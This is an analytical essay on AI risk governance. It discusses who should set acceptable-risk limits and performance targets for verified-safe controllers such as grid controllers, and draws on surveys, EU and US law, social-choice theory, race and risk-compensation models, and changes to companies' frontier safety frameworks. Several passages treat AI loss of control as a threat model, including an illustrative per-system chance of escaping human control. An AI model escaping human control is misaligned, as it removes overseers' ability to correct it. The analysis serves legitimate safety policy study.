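Participants agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), but were lukewarm about every method of finding it. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6, and the risks people accept in daily life scored −0.02. On whether exceeding a risk limit should automatically block deployment, the average was exactly zero, mainly because participants distrusted the risk estimates. The whole design of guaranteed-safe controllers depends on such a rule. A sound proof would address part of this concern, but the world model's error rate would still be an estimate.

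People in the private sector were less supportive of the idea that companies should derive capability limits from acceptable risk. The idea scored −0.08 among them and 0.70 among everyone else.

The survey has weaknesses. Every question was optional, and fewer than 130 people answered the one about who should decide. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking so much about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. They defined their terms around harm, capability and computing power. None of the 13 groups of statements covers who should decide how well a system has to perform.

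### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

Most of the numbers in AI laws determine who has to comply, not how much risk is acceptable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses thresholds of this kind, such as the computing power used in training or the number of users. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

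Article 9 of the Act applies to the grid controller because the Act treats safety components in electricity supply as high-risk. The provider must manage risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", and must test the system against probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to its purpose. The Act gives no figure for the acceptable risk or the thresholds. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

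The meaning of "acceptable" was in dispute before the Act passed. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticized the Commission's draft, which called for reducing risks "as far as possible". They argued that this was unworkable if read narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's version, which allowed for reasonableness and for weighing costs against benefits, and they wanted guidance from regulators and input from affected people to make the judgements legitimate. The final text asks for reduction as far as is "technically feasible", so the disagreement remains. On a narrow reading, the operator might have to use candidate A, which saves 1 per cent, because it is the safest. Such a rule to minimize risk would leave the operator as little choice as a rule to maximize performance. If reasonableness counts, B, C or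 D might be acceptable.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary EU code of practice, published in 2025. Signatories define and justify their own tiers of systemic risk, allow a safety margin and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. Outside assessors also largely use the companies' own limits. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) include whether a company has justified its claim that safeguards keep the remaining risk below its risk tolerance.

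The American state laws follow the same pattern. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by severity, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework explaining the thresholds they use to recognize such risks, but the law does not set the probability at which a risk becomes intolerable. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", again without a figure. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law. From January 2027 it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits from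 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws sets ε. In practice the developer chooses ε, and officials, auditors or courts may object later. Audits and published frameworks make it harder for a company to ignore its own limit, but they do little to correct a limit that was too loose from the start.

### A public ε and a private τ

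The proposals, the survey and the laws all treat tolerated risk as something the public has a stake in, even where a company ends up choosing it. They contain much less about the performance bar. The AI Act comes closest to addressing it, by requiring high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and providers to declare that level in the instructions. That level could serve as a minimum, but the requirement doesn't stop a buyer from demanding far more. The TA1.4 call is also a partial exception, because it covers ways to deliberate about "acceptable risk thresholds or success conditions", and a success condition could well include τ.

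The reason for the division is sensible. A blackout hurts people who had no part in choosing the controller, whereas a controller that saves too little money seems to hurt only its owner. Similarly, companies normally decide how fast their accounting software should be without asking the public.

The reasoning fails when the specification has gaps. As the quantilizer example showed, a higher performance bar can then multiply the harm that the specification misses, even if ε stays the same. If the public sets only ε, it therefore controls only part of the risk it will bear, and the operator can change the rest on its own by moving the bar.

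A private τ can also put pressure on a public ε. Suppose the operator signs a contract promising savings of 10 per cent, then discovers that no candidate within the safety limit can deliver them. It can now tell the regulator that the limit is blocking an essential project. If the regulator had seen the contract before it was signed, the same facts would have been a reason to promise smaller savings.

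Officials should not set every performance bar. The operator knows what the controller costs and how much it has to save to be worth installing, and both change faster than a public body can track. For a robot arm in a locked cage, with a specification that covers nearly everything it could damage, letting the operator choose τ seems fine. The case for giving the public a say gets stronger as the specification leaves out more of the possible harm and as more of that omitted harm falls on outsiders. It is strong for the national grid, where the specification leaves out a lot of possible harm and much of that harm would fall on outsiders.

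### Can the public choose well?

People's attitudes to risk are inconsistent, and combining them can create further problems. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr's observation that societies judge individual and societal risk by separate and often conflicting values. Someone may accept a small personal risk but object to a policy that exposes millions to it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) concludes that AI systems should follow society's preferences where these are clear. For the grid, nearly everyone might reject E, but that leaves the choice among B, C and D open.

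Choosing ε alone may avoid the worst of this. If each person has a favourite value and likes values less the further they are from it, the median favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. The result does not generally extend to two numbers. For example, three equally large groups might vote on three packages. "Cautious" has a strict ε and a low τ, "performance-first" has a loose ε and a high τ, and "ambitious" has a strict ε and a high τ.

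| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with electrical equipment at home | Cautious | Ambitious | Cheap |
| Industrial customers | Ambitious | Cheap | Cautious |
| Control-room engineers | Cheap | Cautious | Ambitious |

The engineers put "ambitious" last because it leaves them a single untried controller. "Cautious" beats "ambitious" by two groups to one, "ambitious" beats "cheap", and "cheap" beats "cautious", so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner. This is a practical argument for keeping τ out of the public decision, and probably a better one than the claim that τ concerns nobody else.

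It is also hard to decide how much weight each person's interests should get. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI system satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Suppose a controller saves 99 households £30 each and costs one household £1,000. The average household gains £19.70, so the controller is acceptable under a rule that counts everyone equally, but not under one that protects whoever is worst off. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such rules encode different values, and recommends reporting who defines a safety boundary and whether it suppresses some groups more than others.

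The unanimity test of Choo and colleagues needs no weights, but it gives every stakeholder a veto, including one who wants the project to fail. The proportional vetoes of Dong and colleagues are a reasonable compromise, but a vendor could exploit them because each group can block only a certain share of the menu. If the vendor adds ten policies that the district in the earlier example likes even less, the district can block four of the twenty under the basic rule, and it will use all four vetoes on the new policies. The two policies it originally blocked will then pass. To prevent this, somebody other than the vendor would have to write the menu.

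A failure in one country's grid can spread to its neighbours, so a limit chosen by one electorate also exposes people who had no vote on it. Experts in the Oxford survey favoured internationally harmonized thresholds, with an average of 1.14, but Ammann writes that timely international agreement on requiring safety "gatekeepers" for AI has become less likely. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proof certificates will help, because countries can check them without trusting each other, much as they verify nuclear treaties. A neighbour could use a certificate to check that the controller meets the limit, but not to judge whether the limit is fair to them.

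Experts can work out the options and leave the choice to others. People do not need to follow a proof to choose between a 1-in-5,000 chance of a blackout with savings of 4 per cent and a 1-in-1,200 chance with savings of 9 per cent. The most common objection to involving the public is that only experts understand the model. Some participants in the survey doubted for this reason that the public could contribute much, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that stakeholders may not know the hard constraints on a task. For example, a citizen who asks for no blackouts at all may not realize that no controller can promise this.

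That division of labour is only partial, because the figures in the options depend on judgements in the world model, such as which household responses to include. An expert who leaves out a response that raises the risk makes every option look safer. Ammann wants tools that expose hidden assumptions and edge cases, so that people can audit the judgements a guarantee rests on. Until such tools work, a panel would need advisers who are independent of the developer.

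On balance, these objections count against asking the public to name a probability from scratch. They are weaker against a panel that chooses among a few options, with independent advice and a regulator to turn its choice into a limit. But such a panel would be slow. It might review ε every few years, while the operator could raise τ at any budget meeting. The operator would feel the most pressure to do so just after a neighbouring grid had announced bigger savings.

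## The argument that competition drives the bar to the maximum

A neighbour's announcement can raise the bar at one budget meeting, but it would take more than that to push the bar all the way up to the best performance a safe controller can reach. The argument that competition will do this needs four premises:

1. Rivals are rewarded for relative performance.
2. Whoever sets the bar feels that reward.
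3. The bar rises at least as fast as the constrained maximum, J*(ε).
4. Nobody with power over the bar gains from slack, the distance between the bar and that maximum.

Even if all four are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A bar that rises as fast as J*(ε) leaves the slack unchanged, so the bar has to rise faster for long enough to close it. If J*(ε) rises 2 points a year and the bar rises 3, a slack of 20 points takes 20 years to close.

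### How well the premises hold up

Many operators do not compete on performance. A national grid is usually a monopoly, so an operator that saves 4 per cent loses no customers to a neighbour that saves 8 per cent. Where competition exists, it may favour safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) points out that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car unless it is both capable and safe.

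But even if the grids that buy controllers don't compete, the companies that sell them do, and a pass-or-fail certificate could make those companies compete harder on performance. Once every vendor can show that it meets the same ε, buyers have little left to compare except the savings. Buyers could avoid this by asking for each controller's verified probability of violation, which would give a controller with a 1-in-5,000 chance an advantage over one with a 1-in-1,200 chance.

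Operators and developers currently choose τ. Moving the decision to a regulator or a citizens' panel would seem to break the link between reward and bar, because neither would lose sales by setting a modest bar. But officials also face some competitive pressure. One anonymous contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, wrote that race dynamics increase lobbying for deregulation and help the largest AI providers create de facto standards. That is one person's view, but governments also compete with each other for investment, which gives them a reason to listen to the lobbyists.

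The claim about speed seems the weakest of the four. An invention can raise J*(ε) much faster than anyone raises the bar, as policy F did when it added 12 points in one step. Demand for performance may also level off. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that when returns diminish, progress in capabilities can increase a reasonable developer's budget for safety. An operator that already saves 14 per cent might prefer to use the next improvement to make its system easier to run. But the slack created by an invention may not last, because once buyers hear about F, they can write its performance into their next contract.

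Many people gain from slack, including engineers, who get to keep a controller they understand, and insurers, who pay fewer claims. Another expert in the same study suggested that developers form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it, which would give one powerful body a reason to keep performance bars low. However, much of the benefit of slack goes to outsiders, who suffer less of the harm that the specification omits, while the company that leaves slack unused bears the whole loss of sales. Whether the company keeps any slack depends on how its own share of the benefit compares with that loss.

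### A two-firm model

A small model with invented numbers makes the comparison explicit. Two firms sell controllers in a market worth 100. Each chooses a performance bar and delivers exactly that performance. Firm 1's share of the market depends on how far its bar is above or below its rival's, according to a logistic rule with a slope of 0.4. A controller with performance τ causes expected harm of 5τ², and the firm pays a fraction λ of it. Firm 1's profit is therefore

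100 / (1 + e^(−0.4(τ₁ − τ₂))) − λ · 5τ₁².

Firms with equal bars get 50 each, and a firm that is one point ahead gets about 60. When the bars are equal, raising one of them slightly brings in revenue at a rate of 10 per point and costs the firm 10λτ per point. The firms stop raising their bars when

10 = 10λτ, or τ = 1/λ.

Firms that bear all the harm choose a bar of 1, and firms that bear a fifth of it choose 5. Suppose a legal ε puts the constrained maximum at 3.

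| Fraction of harm borne, λ | Bar with no legal limit | Bar when J*(ε) = 3 | Slack under the limit | Harm per firm, no limit | Harm per firm, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 1/5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 125 | 45 |

The firms that bear a fifth of the harm stop at the legal limit. The law reduces their expected harm by almost two-thirds but leaves them no slack, so each has to use the best-performing policy the law allows. A cap on ε alone therefore limits risk but does not preserve room for satisficing. Firms that bear more than a third of the harm keep some slack, even though they compete just as directly.

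The limit also makes the firms that bear a fifth of the harm richer. Without it, each earns 50 in revenue and pays 25 for harm, leaving 25. With it, each keeps 41. They would do better still if both chose a bar of 1, but neither can safely do so alone:

| | Rival's bar is 1 | Rival's bar is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Own bar is 1** | 49 | 30 |
| **Own bar is 3** | 60 | 41 |

A firm's payoff is 11 higher with a bar of 3, whatever its rival does. Both firms would gain if both left slack, so the premise that nobody gains from slack is too strong. The argument needs only the weaker claim that no firm gains from being the only one to leave slack.

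The model assumes that harm always rises with performance and that the total market is fixed, so customers as a group gain nothing from better controllers. Changing either assumption could change how high a bar is worth having. The model also treats λ as given, although liability rules can change it.

### Race models

Much later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. The teams' enmity, e, is 0 if they don't mind who succeeds and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

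Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ times that amount, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance when

s · e / μ = 1/n, or s = μ / (en),

provided that this is no more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they take no risks at all.

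A legal minimum safety level of 0.9 would cut the two-team risk from 50 to 10 per cent. Both teams would then choose exactly 0.9, just as the two firms in the earlier model stop at their limit.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase risk. If the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. According to Jensen and colleagues, later work by Emery-Xu and co-authors finds that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Publishing a competitor's best score could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much a small lead is worth.

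*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) replaces teams that calculate their best strategy with developers who copy whatever has worked for others. Suppose unsafe development is twice as fast as safe development. If unsafe development leads to disaster more than 83 per cent of the time, safe development spreads. If it does so less than 50 per cent of the time, unsafe development spreads, and developers as a group are better off for it. Between 50 and 83 per cent, unsafe development still spreads, even though the group would be better off developing safely.

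In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a repeated game of this kind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models, gives the payoffs. An unsafe choice earns a player 2.4 if the opponent plays safe and 2.0 if not, while a safe choice earns 1.0 and 0.6. Each unsafe choice also adds to the player's own risk of losing everything at the end. People who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option despite this risk, which suggests that making competitors bear the losses from their own accidents does not remove the pressure to catch up. However, a game played for small stakes is weak evidence of how a company would behave.

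### Better safety technology can buy more performance

Progress in safety may not relieve the pressure because of *risk compensation*, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving less carefully.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of this effect by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three co-authors. The safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) is a curve that shows the highest performance available at each level of safety. A breakthrough in alignment shifts the curve outwards, so developers could keep the same performance at lower risk. But each can also move along the new curve towards higher performance to beat its rivals, and this competition can cancel the whole safety gain.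 Developers keep the gain if they have already reached a "performance boundary", where any further increase in performance would be prohibitively expensive.

The two-firm model behaves similarly. Suppose researchers cut the harm at every level of performance by a fifth, from 5τ² to 4τ². With no legal limit, firms that bear a fifth of the harm raise their bars from 5 to 6.25, and each firm's expected harm rises from 125 to 156. Modeling Cooperation considers such an overall increase in risk unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions, but firms can offset part of the safety gain under much weaker assumptions.

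A legal ε prevents the breakthrough from increasing expected harm, but it doesn't make the firms safer. If the law effectively limits each firm's expected harm to 45, the breakthrough raises the maximum performance allowed from 3 to about 3.35. Both firms move to the new maximum, so expected harm stays at 45. It would have fallen, to 36, only if the bar had stayed at 3. A limit on risk is therefore not a performance boundary in Modeling Cooperation's sense, because better safety technology raises the performance it allows.

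*Notes on risk compensation* shows that the effect does not require a rival. In its model, a lab chooses a level of capability, C, after other people have done an amount of safety work, S. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The lab's utility is C + k if it avoids catastrophe and 0 otherwise, where k is the value of a world without the new AI, compared with a catastrophe. The lab does best to choose C = S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, it chooses C = 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61 per cent. Doubling S to 4 leads it to choose C = 3, and the chance falls to 47 per cent. If the lab had kept C at 1, the extra safety work would have raised the chance to 78 per cent.

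The amount of compensation depends on how much there is to gain. The same post compares NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, with airlines. Driving slightly faster often wins a race, so racing drivers seem to give up much of their added safety for speed. Flying recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money, so airlines kept most of their safety gains once flying had become common. A grid operator is probably more like an airline, since it can never save more than its running costs. A vendor competing for the operator's contract is more like a racing driver, because a small lead may win the whole contract.

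Jensen and colleagues identify a way to escape the trade-off, though few people would choose it. In their model, developers divide computing power between safety and performance, and their relative performance determines who wins. A sufficiently large subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can barely compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely. A monopolist would have more slack than either firm in the two-firm model, but its customers would have nowhere else to go if it used that slack badly.

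### Can rivals restrain themselves?

The two-firm model combines two reasons to raise the bar: the contest for sales and the harm that firms don't pay for. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these reasons for AI labs racing through the period when AI automates AI research. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent.

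Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of that gap. The contest's share depends on which cause is removed first, and averages 65 per cent over the two orders. That average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent. The scenario's main inputs, including the 18 months and the 75 per cent, come from another group's worked example. Still, the figures suggest that both causes matter, and that making labs pay for more of the harm would leave much of the race intact.

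Gan also finds that rules about safety effort achieve little if they don't limit speed. Requiring each lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 per cent, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 per cent. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down by less than it does.

When each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, adding more labs can reduce the research each one does but still raise the total risk. Similarly, if a third firm that also bears a fifth of its harm joins the two-firm model, each firm's bar falls from 5 to about 4.4, but total expected harm rises from 250 to about 296.

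Firms that meet repeatedly may do better than these models suggest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown, or "pacing". When the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on the firms' expectations. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

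Pacing protects safety in this model, but it doesn't preserve slack. Two equally advanced firms that start below the safety threshold race up to it, then advance exactly as fast as it does. If the threshold represents the constrained maximum, even firms that restrain themselves keep the bar at the maximum, because operating at the threshold carries no risk and they gain nothing by staying below it. They would have a reason to stay below it only if some danger remained below the threshold, as it does when a specification has gaps.

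*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies competition between firms when stopping is permanent. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that keeps wrongly assuming its rival is about to stop. Racing until disaster can become an equilibrium if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each firm doubts that its rival is rational enough ever to stop. Competition therefore need not push performance up without limit, provided the firms can observe each other and trust each other to stop.

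### The Safeguarded AI programme's game

Dalrymple's 2024 programme thesis contains a simpler model, in which two players each choose between a "safe design" with quantitative guarantees and a "mainstream" one without them. Payoffs run from 0 for an accident to 1 for winning the race with a mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned. Dalrymple assumes that a mainstream AI causes an accident half the time and a safe design 0.6 per cent of the time. In the model, a player with a safe design beats a mainstream rival 5 per cent of the time, and a player who loses to an aligned mainstream AI gets 10 per cent of the winner's payoff.

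Safe designs also bring in less money at first. For T years they earn only a fraction α₀ of what mainstream AI would, until the acute danger has passed and the restrictions can end. If γ is the yearly discount factor, the fraction of mainstream value that a safe design retains overall is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

With T = 10 years, α₀ = 16.9 per cent and a discount rate of 5.33 per cent, γᵀ is about 0.595, and α is about 66 per cent. A player's expected payoffs are then:

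| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, a player who chooses mainstream against a safe rival wins 95 per cent of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which contributes 0.475. The small chance of losing to the safe rival adds the rest.

This is a *stag hunt*, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice of safe or mainstream. With Dalrymple's parameters, the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma* when α falls below about 0.51. Both players still prefer mutual safety, but each does better with mainstream whatever the other does. Below about 0.28 the game becomes a *deadlock*, in which the players would rather both choose mainstream than both choose safe.

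Dalrymple marks three points on a chart of T against α₀. The table adds an invented fourth that falls in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Situation | T (years) | α₀ | α | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock |
| Invented intermediate case | 20 | 6% | 0.39 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | Stag hunt |

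Safe designs can sustain cooperation in this game while keeping only about half the value of mainstream AI, so they can satisfice rather than match its performance. But a stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which both players race. With the payoffs above, choosing safe is worthwhile only for a player who thinks the rival is at least 57 per cent likely to do the same. This is why the programme hoped to create a global scientific consensus as well as a technology.

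The game also leaves out most of the rivalry between safe designs. Dalrymple calls these designs "multilateralist" and assumes that a player who loses to one still gets at least 99 per cent of the winner's value. That might be true of an international project that shares its benefits, but a vendor that loses the contract for a national grid gets nothing from it. If the loser kept only 10 per cent, as in the mainstream race, the boundary of the stag hunt would move from 51 to about 88 per cent, and the 66 per cent in Dalrymple's example would give a prisoner's dilemma. Rewards for relative performance would then greatly raise the performance that safe designs need to be an acceptable choice.

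The accident rate matters as much. Dalrymple's sensitivity analysis, which uses a lower discount rate, shows a prisoner's dilemma when mainstream accidents are unlikely, a stag hunt when they are more likely, and no conflict when they are very likely. If the mainstream accident rate is set to 10 per cent and the other main parameters are unchanged, a safe design would have to keep about 91 per cent of mainstream value. An uncertified grid controller might have a far lower accident rate, so safe designs could face a higher bar in ordinary commercial competition than in the race to build transformative AI.

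### Why the programme changed course

Ammann's summary of changes in the revised thesis gives no argument for the view that timely international consensus has become less likely. It refers readers to ARIA's November 2025 interview with Dalrymple, who does not discuss international consensus there. The interview attributes the change of course to the speed of AI progress, since each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations.

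Rapid progress could plausibly make agreement harder, although neither Ammann nor Dalrymple says so explicitly. If mainstream AI produces large returns sooner, players give up more by waiting, which has much the same effect as a higher discount rate. Raising the rate from 5.33 to 10 per cent lowers α from 66 to 49 per cent, just enough to turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Players also have less time to build the trust they need to cooperate in a stag hunt.

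Progress in AI also undercut the plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple told ARIA that the programme would probably have found no team worth selecting, because general AI models would soon have many of the required abilities. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. A grid operator can benefit from such a firewall without any agreement from its rivals.

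### Would cheaper verification relieve the pressure?

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can reply that the cost of proof need not put a safe controller at a lasting disadvantage, because developers can spread that cost over many uses. Ammann plans an open-source toolkit and verified components that other teams can build on. Suppose a world model of a power grid costs £50 million to build, and adapting it to a particular network costs £1 million. A single operator would pay £51 million, but 25 operators sharing the model would pay £3 million each.

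This is a good answer to the worry that uncertified controllers will drive certified ones out of the market. In Dalrymple's game, lower costs raise α₀, and faster proofs may shorten T. Sharing could also narrow the specification gap, since 25 operators will notice more harms missing from the specification than one would. However, an error in the shared model would affect all of them.

Lowering the cost of verification is a weaker answer to competition among certified controllers. A fixed cost that both firms pay does not affect the condition 10 = 10λτ, so removing it leaves their bars unchanged. A cost that grows with performance, however, discourages firms from raising the bar. If verification costs 2 per point of performance, firms that bear a fifth of the harm choose a bar of 4, and making verification free raises it to 5. An operator may also keep an older controller partly because certifying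 a replacement takes a year, and would have one less reason to keep it if certification took an afternoon.

Verification that takes few resources therefore makes it easier to keep ε strict but may make it harder to keep τ low. That is probably a good trade where the specification covers nearly all the possible harm, and a worse one where it doesn't, as with a national grid.

### Weitzman's ratchet

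Economists already use the word "ratchet" for a different problem. In 1980 Martin Weitzman analysed managers whose superiors set next year's target by looking at this year's output. Producing more earns a bonus now but brings a higher target later, so managers hold back. If the target absorbs a fraction a of any excess each year, and the manager discounts the future at rate r, a one-off increase in output is worth only

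r / (r + a)

of the bonus it earns at the time. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and a target that absorbs half the excess, the manager keeps about 9 per cent of the bonus.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a "persistent ratchet effect" in races, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. A team that holds back falls behind, so the fear of losing makes it do more, whereas Weitzman's manager does less for fear of a higher target. The main difference is that a rival's performance raises the bar in a race, and a team cannot control that, while Weitzman's manager can hide the performance that would raise the target.

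Suppose the grid operator's directors raise the savings target whenever a neighbour does better or their own control room beats it. The control-room engineers then have a reason not to mention that the controller could save another 3 per cent. Their silence leaves slack in the target, contrary to the premise that nobody with influence over the bar gains from slack. But the directors don't know the slack exists, and a vendor that offers them the extra 3 per cent could remove it at the next tender.

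## Evidence on how safety limits and performance bars behave under competition

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sold a general-purpose controller with a quantitative safety certificate in a competitive market. The Safeguarded AI programme is still building the tools for one. All the evidence about how competition would affect ε and τ is therefore indirect. AI companies compete hard and write their own safety limits, but they prove nothing about their models. Garages, credit-rating agencies and aircraft makers have dealt with both certificates and competition for decades, but none of them certifies anything much like a neural network.

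### What AI companies have promised

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and twelve have done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares these documents with practice in older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Its researchers, mostly from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0 per cent for a practice the company never mentions to 100 per cent for an exemplary one. Two people scored the frameworks first, and two others checked every score for consistency.

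Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54, so most companies could do much better using practices that already exist. The scores call for some caution because the benchmark is deliberately demanding for a young industry, and the researchers assessed what companies published, not what they did. SaferAI also helped write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42.

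The frameworks contain almost nothing about ε. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI names a lower level of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but neither gives the probability of such harm that it would accept. No company describes how it chose its risk tolerance, and none shows in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that tolerance. The companies did better at explaining who decides whether a model may go ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent.

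This makes the main question hard to answer for AI. If a grid operator promised to avoid "serious blackouts" without saying how often it would tolerate one, it could triple the risk and still claim to have kept its promise. Without a stated number to track, researchers can only look for changes in the wording of such promises.

### Limits that depend on rivals

Some of that wording amounts to a *marginal-risk clause*, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals already impose a similar risk. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI assessed, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

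OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause with more conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The reasoning behind these clauses may be sound for misuse but could be badly wrong for loss of control. A terrorist who can already get help from one unguarded model gains little from a second, so the second developer adds little risk. But suppose each developer's system has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control. The chance that at least one of two such systems escapes is 1.99 per cent, so the second adds almost its full 1 per cent. With twelve systems, the chance is about 11 per cent.

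The exact terms also determine whether the tolerated risk keeps rising. If two developers took turns revising their policies, and each could go 10 per cent above the other's current risk, the tolerated risk would be about ten times higher after 24 revisions. If they could only match each other, it would stop rising at the level of the less careful developer. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would stop the rise sooner, provided outsiders could tell whose safeguards were stronger.

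Other companies define danger partly by comparison with rivals' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's release of an equally capable model could put Meta's model below the threshold. SaferAI's researchers cite concerns that such provisions could weaken standards across the industry. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replied that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if careless ones continue development.

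### How the frameworks changed

Several companies have since rewritten their promises. The table draws on SaferAI's comparison of old and new versions, Anthropic's change log and an analysis by the research organization GovAI.

| Company and date | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full capability tests after three months of accumulated improvements | After six months |
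| Anthropic, May 2025 | Next security standard leaves out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Leaves out all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
| xAI, August 2025 | Outside experts will test the safeguards | Outside experts may receive unredacted documents |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | Threshold for AI that speeds it up "substantially", with no figure |
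| Anthropic, February 2026 | Implied promise to pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable | No such promise |

Google DeepMind's revision also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models, which the previous version did not mention. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, which its final framework dropped. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills.

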